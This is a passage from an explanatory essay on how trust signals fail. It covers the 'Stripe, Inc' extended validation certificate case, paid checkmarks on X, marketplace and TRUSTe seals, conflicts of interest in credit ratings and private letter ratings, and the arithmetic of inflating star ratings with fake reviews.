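David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, told Indicator its test results showed that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. If the 2027 rule works, a missing mark on a large platform will become better evidence that a picture did not come from a mainstream generator, but it will remain poor evidence that the picture did not come from an unmarked generator running on someone's own computer.

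## Verification: seals, checkmarks and verified-seller badges

A content credential ties a file to whoever signed it. Badges with the word "verified" seem to promise more, because the word can mean three things. The certifier may have confirmed the subject's identity, its good conduct or the truth of its claims. A fraudster with a genuine passport can pass an identity check, and a shop with a perfect delivery record can repeat a manufacturer's false specification in good faith. Most badges confirm less than a buyer is likely to assume:

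| Badge | Identity | Good conduct | Truth of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended validation certificate | Yes, the registered company | No | No |
| Twitter's blue checkmark until 2022 | Yes, for well-known accounts | No | No |
| X's paid checkmark | Little beyond a phone number and a payment | No | No |
| Seller checks under the US INFORM Consumers Act | Yes, for larger sellers | No | No |
| eBay's Top Rated Seller | Depends on separate checks | Yes, on deliveries and disputes | No |
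| Amazon's Overall Pick | No | No | Partly, through buyers' ratings |
| TRUSTe's privacy seal | No | Privacy only, largely on the site's word | Only those in its privacy policy |

### Extended validation and "Stripe, Inc"

An extended validation (EV) certificate names the company behind a website as well as the domain. For years browsers displayed the company's name beside the web address, so that people could look for it before typing in a password or card number.

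In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that the name proved little. American company names are unique only within a state, so Carroll registered a "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, although the well-known payment processor of that name is incorporated in Delaware. Comodo, a certificate authority (CA), then sold Carroll an EV certificate for the Kentucky company. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes Carroll as saying that the process cost $177 and took less than an hour of work. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after the company was formed. According to CyberScoop's *It’s easy to fake Extended Validation certificates, research shows*, Safari on iPhones showed the company name in place of the web address, so the two sites could look identical there.

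Comodo revoked Carroll's EV certificate for "Stripe, Inc" in March 2018 even though everything in it was accurate. GoDaddy then issued Carroll another and soon revoked that too. Participants on Mozilla's public mailing list argued over both decisions in Hardeman (2018), *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Hardeman, who started the thread, conceded that the new certificate was "technically not a mis-issuance" and thought that made it worse for EV. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla defended the revocations because industry rules require certificate authorities (CAs) to revoke misleading certificates. Others asked why the payment processor deserved the name more than Carroll did. Comodo CA (2018) later apologised to Carroll, saying it knew of no attempt to deceive anyone, and changed its policy to stress deceptive, criminal or harmful use as the reason for revoking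 a certificate in such cases. The new policy protects honest companies that share a name, but the CA may not act until someone has misused a certificate.

The indicator would still have been useful if people had been more careful when it was missing. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this in Chrome. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the company name from 1 per cent of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1 per cent who still saw it, with millions of users in each group. Users submitted forms on EV sites at almost the same rate with the name (43.45 per cent) as without it (43.49 per cent). They accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card 55.5 and 55.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Those who saw the name were more likely to click on it and open a panel of site information, but they rarely did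 anything there, so some of the clicks may have been accidental.

Thompson and colleagues also surveyed 1,242 people in America and Britain about screenshots of a PayPal or HSBC login page. Some screenshots gave the company's country as Mexico, Russia or Brazil. This had no significant effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8 per cent of any group remarked on the country code.

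All six researchers worked at Google, which wanted a simpler address bar, but the experiment was far larger than any earlier one and measured what people did on real sites. Its main limitation is that the sites were genuine, and a missing company name might have made people suspicious on a page with an odd address. People also visited one of the 20 busiest EV sites less often without the indicator, 14.3 times on average instead of 18.6, although this comparison did not adjust for how much each group browsed.

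Apple removed the company name shown for extended validation (EV) certificates from Safari's address bar in 2018. O'Brien (2019), in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, announced that Chrome 77 would move the name to the panel behind the lock icon, partly because the indicator could show people "actively confusing company names". Firefox 70 followed in October 2019. The PKI Consortium (2019), which represents the certificate industry, objected that the browser makers were relying on mistaken or incomplete analyses. Its members had an interest in keeping the display, since certificate authorities charge more for EV certificates and the display was a large part of what they were selling.

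Software can still read the company's name in the certificate, along with its registration number and the state or country that registered it. An AI agent that already knew the payment processor's registration number could tell the two Stripes apart. Without that number, the agent would be little better off than a person reading the address bar.

### When the checkmark went on sale

Twitter introduced its blue checkmark in 2009, after people impersonated celebrities on the site. Staff checked that accounts of public interest were genuine. Many users took the mark as a sign of status, though it was never a judgement of conduct or honesty.

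On 9 November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began giving the same mark to subscribers who paid $7.99 a month, without checking who they were. Impersonations started at once. An account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free, and the real company apologised for the confusion. Other accounts with the mark posed as Nintendo, the arms maker Lockheed Martin and the basketball player LeBron James. Twitter suspended sign-ups within two days.

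The $8 fee did not deter impostors, since the fake Eli Lilly account needed only a few hours. The old checkmarks also stayed up until April 2023, so for several months the same symbol could mean either that staff had confirmed an account or that its owner had paid. Users had to click on it to find out which.

When Twitter restarted paid verification in December 2022, it required a confirmed phone number, reviewed accounts before granting the checkmark and temporarily removed it from anyone who changed their name or photo. These rules make quick impersonation harder, but they don't establish who holds the account. Meta, which began selling a similar mark on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, also charges for it but asks individual buyers for government identification that matches their profile.

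On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms. The misleading paid checkmark was one of three breaches, according to Bellissens (2026) in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Act does not require platforms to verify their users, but the Commission held that X could not tell people it had verified accounts when it had not. In *Renting credibility*, written for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue that scammers exploit the confusion and that the greater danger is how X's algorithm treats accounts with the mark. X gives subscribers' replies more prominence, so scammers who pay for the badge also get a larger audience.

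On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposed changes to its blue checkmark (Europa Press, *Bruselas da por buenos los cambios de Musk en la marca azul*, 2026). X has six months to comply (Novinky.cz, *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X*, 2026). It is asking an EU court to annul the decision against it, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

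### Marketplace badges

Marketplaces have a stronger reason than social networks to know who their users are, because they handle payments. In America the INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, requires them to check any seller who, within 12 months, makes at least 200 sales of new goods and takes at least $5,000. The marketplace has 10 days to collect the seller's bank details, tax number, email address, phone number and proof of identity, and another 10 to verify them. It must ask sellers every year whether anything has changed and suspend those who don't answer. Sellers who take $20,000 or more a year must also disclose their name, address and contact details to buyers, although people who work from home can keep part of the address private. The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection regulator, and the states enforce the Act.

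A seller has to meet both thresholds to be covered. Someone who sells 199 laptop chargers at $100 each takes in $19,900 but falls outside the Act, and could in principle open another account and do it again. Many marketplaces check smaller sellers anyway. Congress passed the law mainly to stop thieves and counterfeiters from selling anonymously. An identity check suits that purpose because it helps buyers and the police find a seller afterwards and makes it harder for a banned seller to return, but it doesn't test the products. The EU's Digital Services Act has similar rules and also has each trader certify for itself that it will offer only products that comply with EU law.

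Some badges do measure sellers' conduct. To become an eBay Top Rated Seller in America, a seller needs an account at least 90 days old, with at least 100 transactions and $1,000 in sales over the past year. No more than 0.5 per cent of transactions may end in a cancellation by the seller or an unresolved dispute, and no more than 3 per cent may ship late. eBay can check most of this in its own records, so a seller would have to fake transactions to cheat. But the badge is a poor guide to a product's safety, since a dangerous charger can arrive on time and work for months.

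Amazon gives its Overall Pick badge to products rather than sellers. It describes its picks as highly rated, well priced and ready to ship, but does not publish the formula. Its Best Seller badge goes to the product that sells most in its category. Sellers can influence the inputs to both badges, since fake reviews raise ratings, and price cuts and advertising raise sales. A badge then makes shoppers more likely to buy the product, which raises its sales again. AI agents also respond to such badges, and an agent that picks by badge would increase those sales further.

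Advertising also gives the platform a reason to assign badges badly. Suppose a platform takes a 15 per cent commission on a $25 charger, or $3.75. If sellers pay 50 cents for each click on an advert and one click in ten leads to a sale, adverts bring in another $5 per sale. A badge that sends shoppers straight to the best charger could cost the platform more in lost advertising than it earns in commission. The platform could also favour heavy advertisers when it assigns the badge. But satisfied buyers come back, and a platform that misleads them too often will lose both commission and advertising revenue.

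Outsiders can't tell how Amazon balances these interests, because they see neither the formula nor the decisions. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024. In an antitrust suit filed in 2023, the FTC and 17 states alleged that Amazon deliberately filled its search results with irrelevant adverts because they were profitable. Amazon disputes this. The complaint is about where adverts appeared and does not establish that Amazon sells its badges.

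### Edelman's test of TRUSTe

Benjamin Edelman, then a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, compared websites with and without the TRUSTe seal, the best-known privacy seal of the 2000s. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on their own descriptions of how they handled personal data and on complaints from users.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, started from about 529,000 of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, and compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software automatically gave a different email address to each web form and counted the junk mail that arrived, and it installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

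| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

The TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. The odds that a site was untrustworthy were therefore about 2.2 times as high if it had the seal. A reader should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal, although about 19 in 20 sealed sites were trustworthy.

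The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of domain, and again when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads. These checks matter because popular commercial sites might fail more tests simply by having more forms and downloads. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single address entered there received 485 emails a week.

Edelman attributes the pattern to adverse selection, in which untrustworthy parties seek a signal more eagerly than trustworthy ones. He predicted that it would worsen, because later members could exploit the good reputation that the first members had earned for the seal. Archived member lists fit the prediction. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4 per cent, presumably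 because the full list includes members outside the provider's ranking. The trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because Edelman applied recent ratings to old lists, and bad sites that had since closed probably had no rating.

BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and Edelman suggests that this kept bad sites out. But three bad sites out of 287 are too few to prove it. If BBBOnLine's members were no better than other sites, there would be about seven bad ones on average, and three or fewer would occur by chance roughly 7 per cent of the time. Edelman also writes that the good result holds among sites with forms or downloads, but the estimate he prints for them is negative, though not statistically significant, so either the text or the minus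 sign is wrong. The careful checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman looked, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### TRUSTe's reply and the regulator's case

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study. It said that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes before passing. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful tool but not an authority on privacy. Of the four members Edelman had named as untrustworthy, TRUSTe said two had left the programme, one had appeared on its list because of a database error, and the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme.

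The point about privacy has some force, because a site can follow its privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. But TRUSTe also sold the seal as a way to win customers' confidence, and few of them would have known what it didn't cover. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that the two former members had held seals for at least 8 and 13 months, and that TRUSTe had listed the site it disowned for at least 17 months. An agent that checked the seal against TRUSTe's own list would have accepted that site. TRUSTe's terms also prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

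In 1999, the FTC endorsed seals like TRUSTe's as an alternative to stricter regulation. In November 2014, it accused TRUSTe of failing to carry out more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and January 2013. It also said TRUSTe had let members keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. In *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company says the missed reviews were fewer than 10 per cent of those due and concerned clients with multiyear contracts. Consumer groups called the payment too small to deter anyone. The FTC answered that the payment was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it skipped, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*.

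The FTC's case concerns renewals that TRUSTe granted without the promised check, which is misissuance. It does not confirm Edelman's result, because the FTC did not measure whether sealed sites were worse than others. The two findings suggest a common cause. TRUSTe earned a fee for every site it certified and nothing for those it turned away, so a thorough review cost money to carry out and lost TRUSTe the fee if the site failed.

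### Seals and sales

Edelman argued that a seal can survive without being evidence that a site is trustworthy because some shoppers are slow to learn to ignore it or never do, so sites keep paying for it. In *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (2013), a seal provider randomly showed or hid its seal during 9,098 shopping sessions at an online retailer, and shoppers who saw it were more likely to buy. The provider had an interest in the result, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything but the seal. Özpolat and Jank, in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, found that seals helped small retailers most and had more effect on new shoppers, but that displaying more than two could reduce sales.

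Shoppers do not trust every seal. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 757 people in which those who doubted a seal felt manipulated by the site and trusted it less. The paper notes that earlier studies often used famous seals and introduced them favourably, which would have made positive results more likely. The experiment measured attitudes, not purchases, so it does not overturn the sales evidence.

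A seal can raise sales without being accurate, because shoppers respond to what they believe about it. The effect on sales is largest for small shops and new customers, which may help to explain Edelman's result, since a fraudulent shop is usually unknown and has few returning customers. Lins and colleagues put the usual cost of a seal at $2,500 to $75,000 a year. An honest shop that makes $5 on each $25 charger needs 500 extra sales to recover $2,500, while a shop that takes the money and sends nothing needs only 100, if it keeps the seal long enough to make them. TRUSTe revoked two seals in its first ten years, according to a count Edelman cites.

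## Capture: credit ratings and who pays for the grade

Like TRUSTe, credit rating agencies earn most of their fees from the parties they judge, and have done so since the 1970s. Their record is easier to study than TRUSTe's because bonds have prices and some bonds default.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and several kinds of C to D, for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of the letters. Each step is called a notch, so a bond that goes from BBB to BB+ has dropped two notches. Bonds graded BBB− or better are "investment grade", and many funds are not allowed to buy anything lower. The subject of the rating is the issuer, the company or public body that borrows. The best-known certifiers are S&P, Moody's and Fitch.

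### S&P's switch in 1974

Investors used to pay for ratings, mostly by buying the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share the publications without paying. The new arrangement, called issuer-pays, is the best-known case of subject-pays, in which the graded party pays for the grade.

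Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, by Jiang, Stanford and Xie, compares the grades both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging, its grades rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Because Moody's graded the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five from, say, A to AA. It cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved about $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

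This doesn't by itself show that S&P's new grades were worse. S&P might have been too strict before 1974, and the issuers' fees might have paid for better analysis. But S&P's grades rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, and there is no reason better analysis would have raised the grades of only those bonds.

### Competition and consulting fees

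An issuer that pays for its rating can also choose which agency to pay. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened as Fitch grew into a serious rival to S&P and Moody's. The two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and became worse at predicting default. Competition usually improves a product for its buyer, and here the buyer is the issuer, who wants a higher grade. Fitch did not grow at random, however, so other changes in the same industries and years could explain part of the result.

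Agencies also sell consulting to companies they grade, such as advice on risk management or on how a planned merger would affect their grade. In 2010 India's market regulator began requiring agencies to disclose which issuers paid them for such services. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, matched these disclosures to the grades of 7,083 Indian firms from 2010 to 2015. Of these firms, 473 bought consulting from an agency that graded them.

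Baghai and Becker compared the grades that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year, and found that an agency that sold the firm consulting graded it about 0.3 notches higher than the others did. Without this comparison, consulting clients' grades were about three notches higher than other firms', but most of that gap exists because strong companies buy more consulting. Agencies sold it to 31 per cent of AAA issuers and to fewer than 1 per cent of those below investment grade. For firms with split grades near the thresholds in Indian regulation, such as BBB−, agencies that sold consulting gave grades about one notch higher, although Baghai and Becker urge caution about this result because they selected those firms by their grades.

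Consulting clients defaulted more often than other firms with the same grade, and their default rate rose with the amount they had paid. The consultants might have learned something good about their clients that the other agencies missed, but then the clients should have defaulted no more often than those other firms. The agencies kept their consulting in separate subsidiaries behind internal firewalls, which evidently did not stop fees from influencing grades. An earlier study of a small set of American bonds found no statistical link between fees and grades, but Baghai and Becker point out that its estimates were imprecise.

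### The mortgage ratings of 2007 and 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into pools and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer could earn an AAA grade even if many of the loans were risky. Suppose a pool holds ten loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if four or more default. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is about 1.3 per cent. If they default either all together, as in a housing slump, or not at all, the chance is 10 per cent. The grade therefore depended heavily on the agency's estimate of how likely the loans were to default together. When American house prices fell, many more loans defaulted together than the agencies had assumed, and the agencies downgraded many of these securities in 2007 and 2008.

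The agencies had reasons not to look for this mistake, though an honest agency with a poor model could also have made it. They advised banks on how to structure a deal to get the grade the banks wanted, then graded it. The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, alleging that its business with the banks had influenced its grades. Baghai and Becker quote an email from the case in which someone, apparently a client, complained that S&P could not be impartial when "the better the rating the more money we make". S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion. Coffee (2011) wrote in *Ratings Reform* that few disinterested observers doubted that inflated ratings and conflicts of interest had made the crisis worse.

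That is probably right, but the crisis is weaker evidence about how the choice of who pays affects grades than the comparisons of S&P with Moody's and of Indian agencies with one another. Bad models and conflicts of interest pushed the grades in the same direction, and we can't observe what the grades would have been if investors had paid.

Since 2009, a US rule has barred rating agencies from grading products they helped design. Baghai and Becker question how much the rule changes, because design advice is hard to distinguish from the ordinary feedback an agency gives while grading a product.

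### Rules that read grades

A grade matters to an issuer partly because regulations refer to it. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that these rules could give ratings a large effect on demand for bonds even if the ratings contained no information about risk.

American life insurers show how such a rule works. Regulators require an insurer to hold capital, a cushion of its own money, in case its investments lose value. The states regulate insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates the standards. For each bond, a formula multiplies the bond's value on the insurer's books by a percentage that depends on the grade. In 2021 the NAIC replaced six broad bands of grades with twenty narrow ones. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, and Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market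 Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, give charges before and after the change. The newer figure for BBB comes from The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*. For a $100 million corporate bond, before an adjustment for diversification, they come to:

| Grade | Capital required before 2021 | Capital required since |
|---|---|---|
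| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A− | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | About $1.5 million |
| BB+ | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB− | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

This formula is an early machine reader of a trust signal. It converts a grade into a number, with no input for the bond's market price or for who paid the agency. For a long time, the regulators' own analysts at the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office reviewed many of the bonds first. Around the start of 2004, the NAIC largely exempted bonds that a recognised agency had graded (Insurance Journal, 2003). By 2025 this exemption covered roughly 80 per cent of insurers' fixed-income securities (Structured Finance Association, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*, 2025). The NAIC does not vet the agencies either. Its staff acknowledged in a March 2026 briefing that an agency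 needs only federal registration and that regulators were "relying on them with no oversight" (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, 2026).

A security breach in the summer of 2026 showed how much the system depends on the grades. In mid-June an intruder got into the NAIC's computers and reached data belonging to rating agencies. Some agencies then paused their data feeds. On 18 June the NAIC stopped assigning regulatory categories based on agencies' grades, and the feeds did not resume until early August, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026).

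The six old bands encouraged insurers to buy the riskiest bonds in each band, since an A− bond paid more interest than an AAA bond and required the same capital. The twenty bands removed most of that incentive, but they also gave insurers a financial reason to care about almost every notch. An insurer with many A− bonds could buy safer ones, or it could keep the ones it had and look for an agency that would rate them higher.

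### Private letters

A private-letter rating is a grade that the agency shows only to the party that paid for it and a few others. The capital formula treats it like a public rating. Life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5 to about 12 per cent of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. Most of their private letters come from three smaller agencies, Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS.

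Investors who use the letters say they want to keep sensitive information private. This explanation can be tested against the 2021 reform, which raised some insurers' capital requirements much more than others'. If privacy were the only motive, both groups should have taken up private letters at similar rates. Gschossmann and colleagues found that the insurers whose requirements rose most turned to letters most, especially if they were short of capital. A typical difference in exposure to the reform (one standard deviation) added 0.77 percentage points to the share of an insurer's bonds with private letters, which had averaged about 1.57 per cent. Drexler and Polacek found that large insurers had started as early as 2018, the year after the NAIC disclosed the new charges.

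The two papers disagree about what happened next. In Gschossmann and colleagues' data, the effect was still growing at the end of 2024. Drexler and Polacek found that it peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025, and they suggest that new reporting rules made inflated grades harder to get. But insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds kept growing, so insurers that the reform had hardly touched may instead have caught up.

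Gschossmann and colleagues also tested whether private ratings were inflated. They compared bonds from the same company in the same quarter and found that the privately rated ones carried capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower, which frees $1.9 million on a $100 million bond. When a bond moved from a public to a private grade, its charge fell. The reform led the most affected insurers to hold bonds that were safer on paper, but correcting the private grades for this inflation removes about half of that improvement.

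In June 2026 a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School drew wider attention to the subject. Insurers were about twice as likely to write down privately rated bonds as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, meaning they recorded a loss because they no longer expected to get all their money back. The researchers estimated that private grades were two to three notches too high, so that a private BBB is about as risky as a public BB+ or BB. Agencies also downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. When a bond moved from review by the NAIC's own analysts to a private letter rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell. The researchers estimated that accurate grades would require insurers to hold $4.5 billion more capital.

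### How much of the gap is inflation?

KBRA, which sells private letters, published a rebuttal within days (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026) that made several fair points. A write-down is an accounting judgement by the insurer, not a default, and the study counted a one-dollar write-down the same as one of several million. It inferred the gap of two or three notches from the write-downs rather than observing it. The strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which make up only about 10 per cent of the privately rated holdings, yet the capital estimate marked down every private grade by two notches. The data also did not show which agency had issued each grade, so the study can't support a charge against KBRA or any other single agency.

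Cox and colleagues also argued that the sum is small, putting the study's estimate at about $4 billion, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the industry's capital. That is reassuring about the industry as a whole but less so about particular insurers. Private letters make up more than 20 per cent of some insurers' rated portfolios, and losses in a recession would probably be larger than in the mild years the study covers.

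KBRA's *Private and Public Ratings* reports that the agency's private and public grades have been about equally stable, with scores of 96.1 and 96 per cent. But these scores don't measure accuracy, because an agency that never changed a grade would look perfectly stable however many of the bonds it rated defaulted.

Drexler and Polacek's September paper avoids some of these objections because it uses defaults and market prices instead of write-downs. It covers bonds and asset-backed securities that life insurers bought from 2020 to 2025. Privately rated ones paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated ones with the same grade and similar terms. The gap between A− and BBB− among publicly rated bonds is 1.20 points, so buyers were treating a private grade as if it were about three notches lower.

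Buyers also demand extra interest on bonds that are hard to sell, which an agency can rightly ignore because a grade is supposed to predict only default. Drexler and Polacek measured the two risks separately. Privately rated bonds had a default rate about 0.5 percentage points higher than similar public ones, which they equate to one notch. They measured how hard the bonds were to sell by how far prices fell when insurers sold large amounts. This accounted for about 0.47 points of the extra interest if insurers sold their entire holding of a bond. One notch at this level is worth 0.57 points, so default risk and illiquidity together explain roughly 1.04 of the 1.26 points, in nearly equal parts. An estimate based on interest rates alone would have greatly overstated how inflated the private ratings were.

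For bonds graded BBB+ or better, however, the default rate was 1.3 percentage points higher for private grades, equivalent to three notches of inflation. Below that, Drexler and Polacek found no difference. In the Columbia study, the gap was widest for the riskiest bonds, which is nearly the reverse. The two papers measured different events, and Drexler and Polacek's sample contained only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. They also counted a bond as defaulted when an insurer reported it in the NAIC's lowest category, which depends on grades, so slow downgrades might have hidden some defaults. Private grades look too high on average in all these studies, but it is unclear which grades are most inflated.

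The difference in default rates almost disappeared when Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid the same interest. Buyers had evidently recognised the extra risk and demanded higher interest for it. Drexler and Polacek conclude that the inflation of grades is mainly a problem for regulators. An insurer that buys a privately rated bond earns extra interest for the risk, but the capital formula uses only the grade, so the insurer has to hold only as much capital as it would for a safer bond.

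### Overriding a grade

An earlier NAIC study of 109 securities found that their private grades were, on average, three notches higher than the grades the NAIC's staff had previously given them. Insurers would mostly seek a private grade when they expected a better one, so the sample probably overstates the typical gap. The NAIC published the study in June 2024, withdrew it in May 2025 after objections from the industry, and has not published a corrected version.

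In November 2024 the NAIC adopted a process for overruling individual grades. It planned to start in January 2026, and some reports give that as the date the power took effect, but KBRA's *Private Credit* notes that the start was delayed. The NAIC's minutes record that the necessary software was working only in August 2026. According to Sonnichsen and colleagues, a challenge goes through these steps:

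1. A state regulator or a member of the NAIC's staff flags a grade that looks unreasonable.
2. A committee of the NAIC's analysts decides whether to take up the case.
3. The NAIC asks the insurers that hold the bond for information, which they have 45 days to provide, with a possible extension of another 45.
4. The analysts grade the bond themselves. The case continues only if their grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches.
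5. The insurer can put its case to a group of state regulators, with the agency's help if it wishes, and the regulators then vote.

The three-notch threshold will leave much of the inflation uncorrected. Suppose an agency privately grades a $100 million bond BBB and the NAIC's analysts think it deserves BB+. The difference is two notches, so the insurer keeps holding about $1.5 million against the bond instead of $3.15 million. If regulators reject a grade, the insurer can use any grade it has from another recognised agency. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, is concerned about such "ratings shopping" in private credit, according to Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025). Sonnichsen and colleagues expect regulators to use their power to reject grades very rarely, in only the most egregious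 cases.

The NAIC is also drafting a way to assess whole agencies, and it might stop accepting grades from any that persistently perform badly. This would be similar to the power browser makers have over certificate authorities, though outsiders still couldn't see the private grades. Fitch suggested that the NAIC follow European and British bank supervisors, who compare each agency's three-year default rates with a benchmark range for each level of risk. This would catch an agency whose BBB bonds default as often as other agencies' BB bonds, even if it documents its methods carefully. KBRA supports the project but wants it to concentrate on agencies' governance and controls, and not to push them towards the same opinions. In August 2026 the NAIC's working group sent the draft back for revision.

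### Does payment by the subject inflate grades?

The case against subject-pays is an argument with five premises:

1. The agency's income depends on the party it grades.
2. That party gains from a higher grade.
3. That party can take its business elsewhere if the grade disappoints.
4. The agency expects to lose less from an inflated grade than it would lose with the customer.
5. This incentive affects the people who set the grades.

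If all five are true, some grades will be higher than the evidence supports. Few people dispute that issuers provide most of the agencies' revenue, and the interest savings after 1974 and the capital charges since 2021 show what a higher grade is worth. Issuers can often go to a competing agency or seek a second opinion. The Indian results are good evidence that the incentive influences the graders, since agencies with firewalls still favoured their consulting clients.

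Defenders of the agencies mostly attack the fourth premise. They say an agency's business depends on its reputation, which isn't worth losing for a few extra fees. This would explain why the measured effect of payment is often small. S&P's grades rose by about 0.6 of a modern notch after 1974, and the gap for Indian consulting clients was 0.3. Reputation presumably holds grades down when many investors can see them, compare them with prices and remember the failures.

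Reputation is a weaker check on private letter ratings, because few people can see the grade and defaults are rare. In Drexler and Polacek's data, 0.09 per cent of publicly rated investment-grade bonds defaulted each year, against 0.43 per cent of privately rated ones. An agency with 200 such bonds would have an 84 per cent chance of a year without defaults at the lower rate and a 42 per cent chance at the higher one, so a clean year is only about twice as likely for a careful agency as for a lax one. Even an agency that everyone knows to be lax may keep its customers, because the capital formula accepts its grades until a regulator intervenes.

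The other objection is that investor-paid agencies also please their customers. Drexler and Polacek describe private letters as ratings that investors pay for, but the grades are still inflated. Earlier research mostly found that investor-paid grades were stricter, as S&P's were before 1974. Egan-Jones, now one of the main sellers of private letters, told American regulators in 2002 that agencies should separate ratings from consulting because consulting compromised them. Gschossmann and colleagues cite recent research that finds Egan-Jones's grades too optimistic.

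This objection shows that having investors pay does not by itself solve the problem, but most of the argument still holds. An investor deciding what to buy wants an accurate grade, whereas an insurer that has already chosen a bond benefits from a high one because it reduces the capital the insurer must hold. The insurer uses the grade to assess the bond, but the regulator then uses it to assess the insurer, which has paid for the evidence. It is also unclear how many of the ratings investors pay for, since KBRA's disclosure lists issuers and underwriters among those who pay for its ratings.

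The first premise should therefore refer to whoever gains from a high grade, issuer or investor. The argument then covers both S&P after 1974 and the private letters. It also explains why S&P could be stricter before 1974, when investors paid it to tell them which bonds to avoid.

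## Reputation: review platforms and faked feedback

A credit rating comes from one agency, while a product's star rating comes from hundreds of customers, none of whom the seller should have paid. A review platform asks buyers for a score, usually from one to five stars, removes the reviews that look fake and averages the rest. One buyer knows only whether their own charger worked, but two hundred buyers together can show that one in ten fails. Even an average of honest reviews can mislead slightly, because people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post.

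The platform can do this arithmetic correctly and still publish a misleading number, because sellers can add reports of their own. If a product has N genuine reviews averaging a stars, the number of five-star fakes that would lift the average to t is:

fakes needed = N × (t − a) ÷ (5 − t)

A charger with 20 genuine reviews averaging 3.8 stars needs 15 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.3, while one with 200 genuine reviews and the same average needs 143. Ratings are therefore easiest to inflate for products and businesses with few reviews. Raising an average also gets harder as it nears five stars, so the charger with 20 reviews would need 100 fakes to reach 4.8.

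### Hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia

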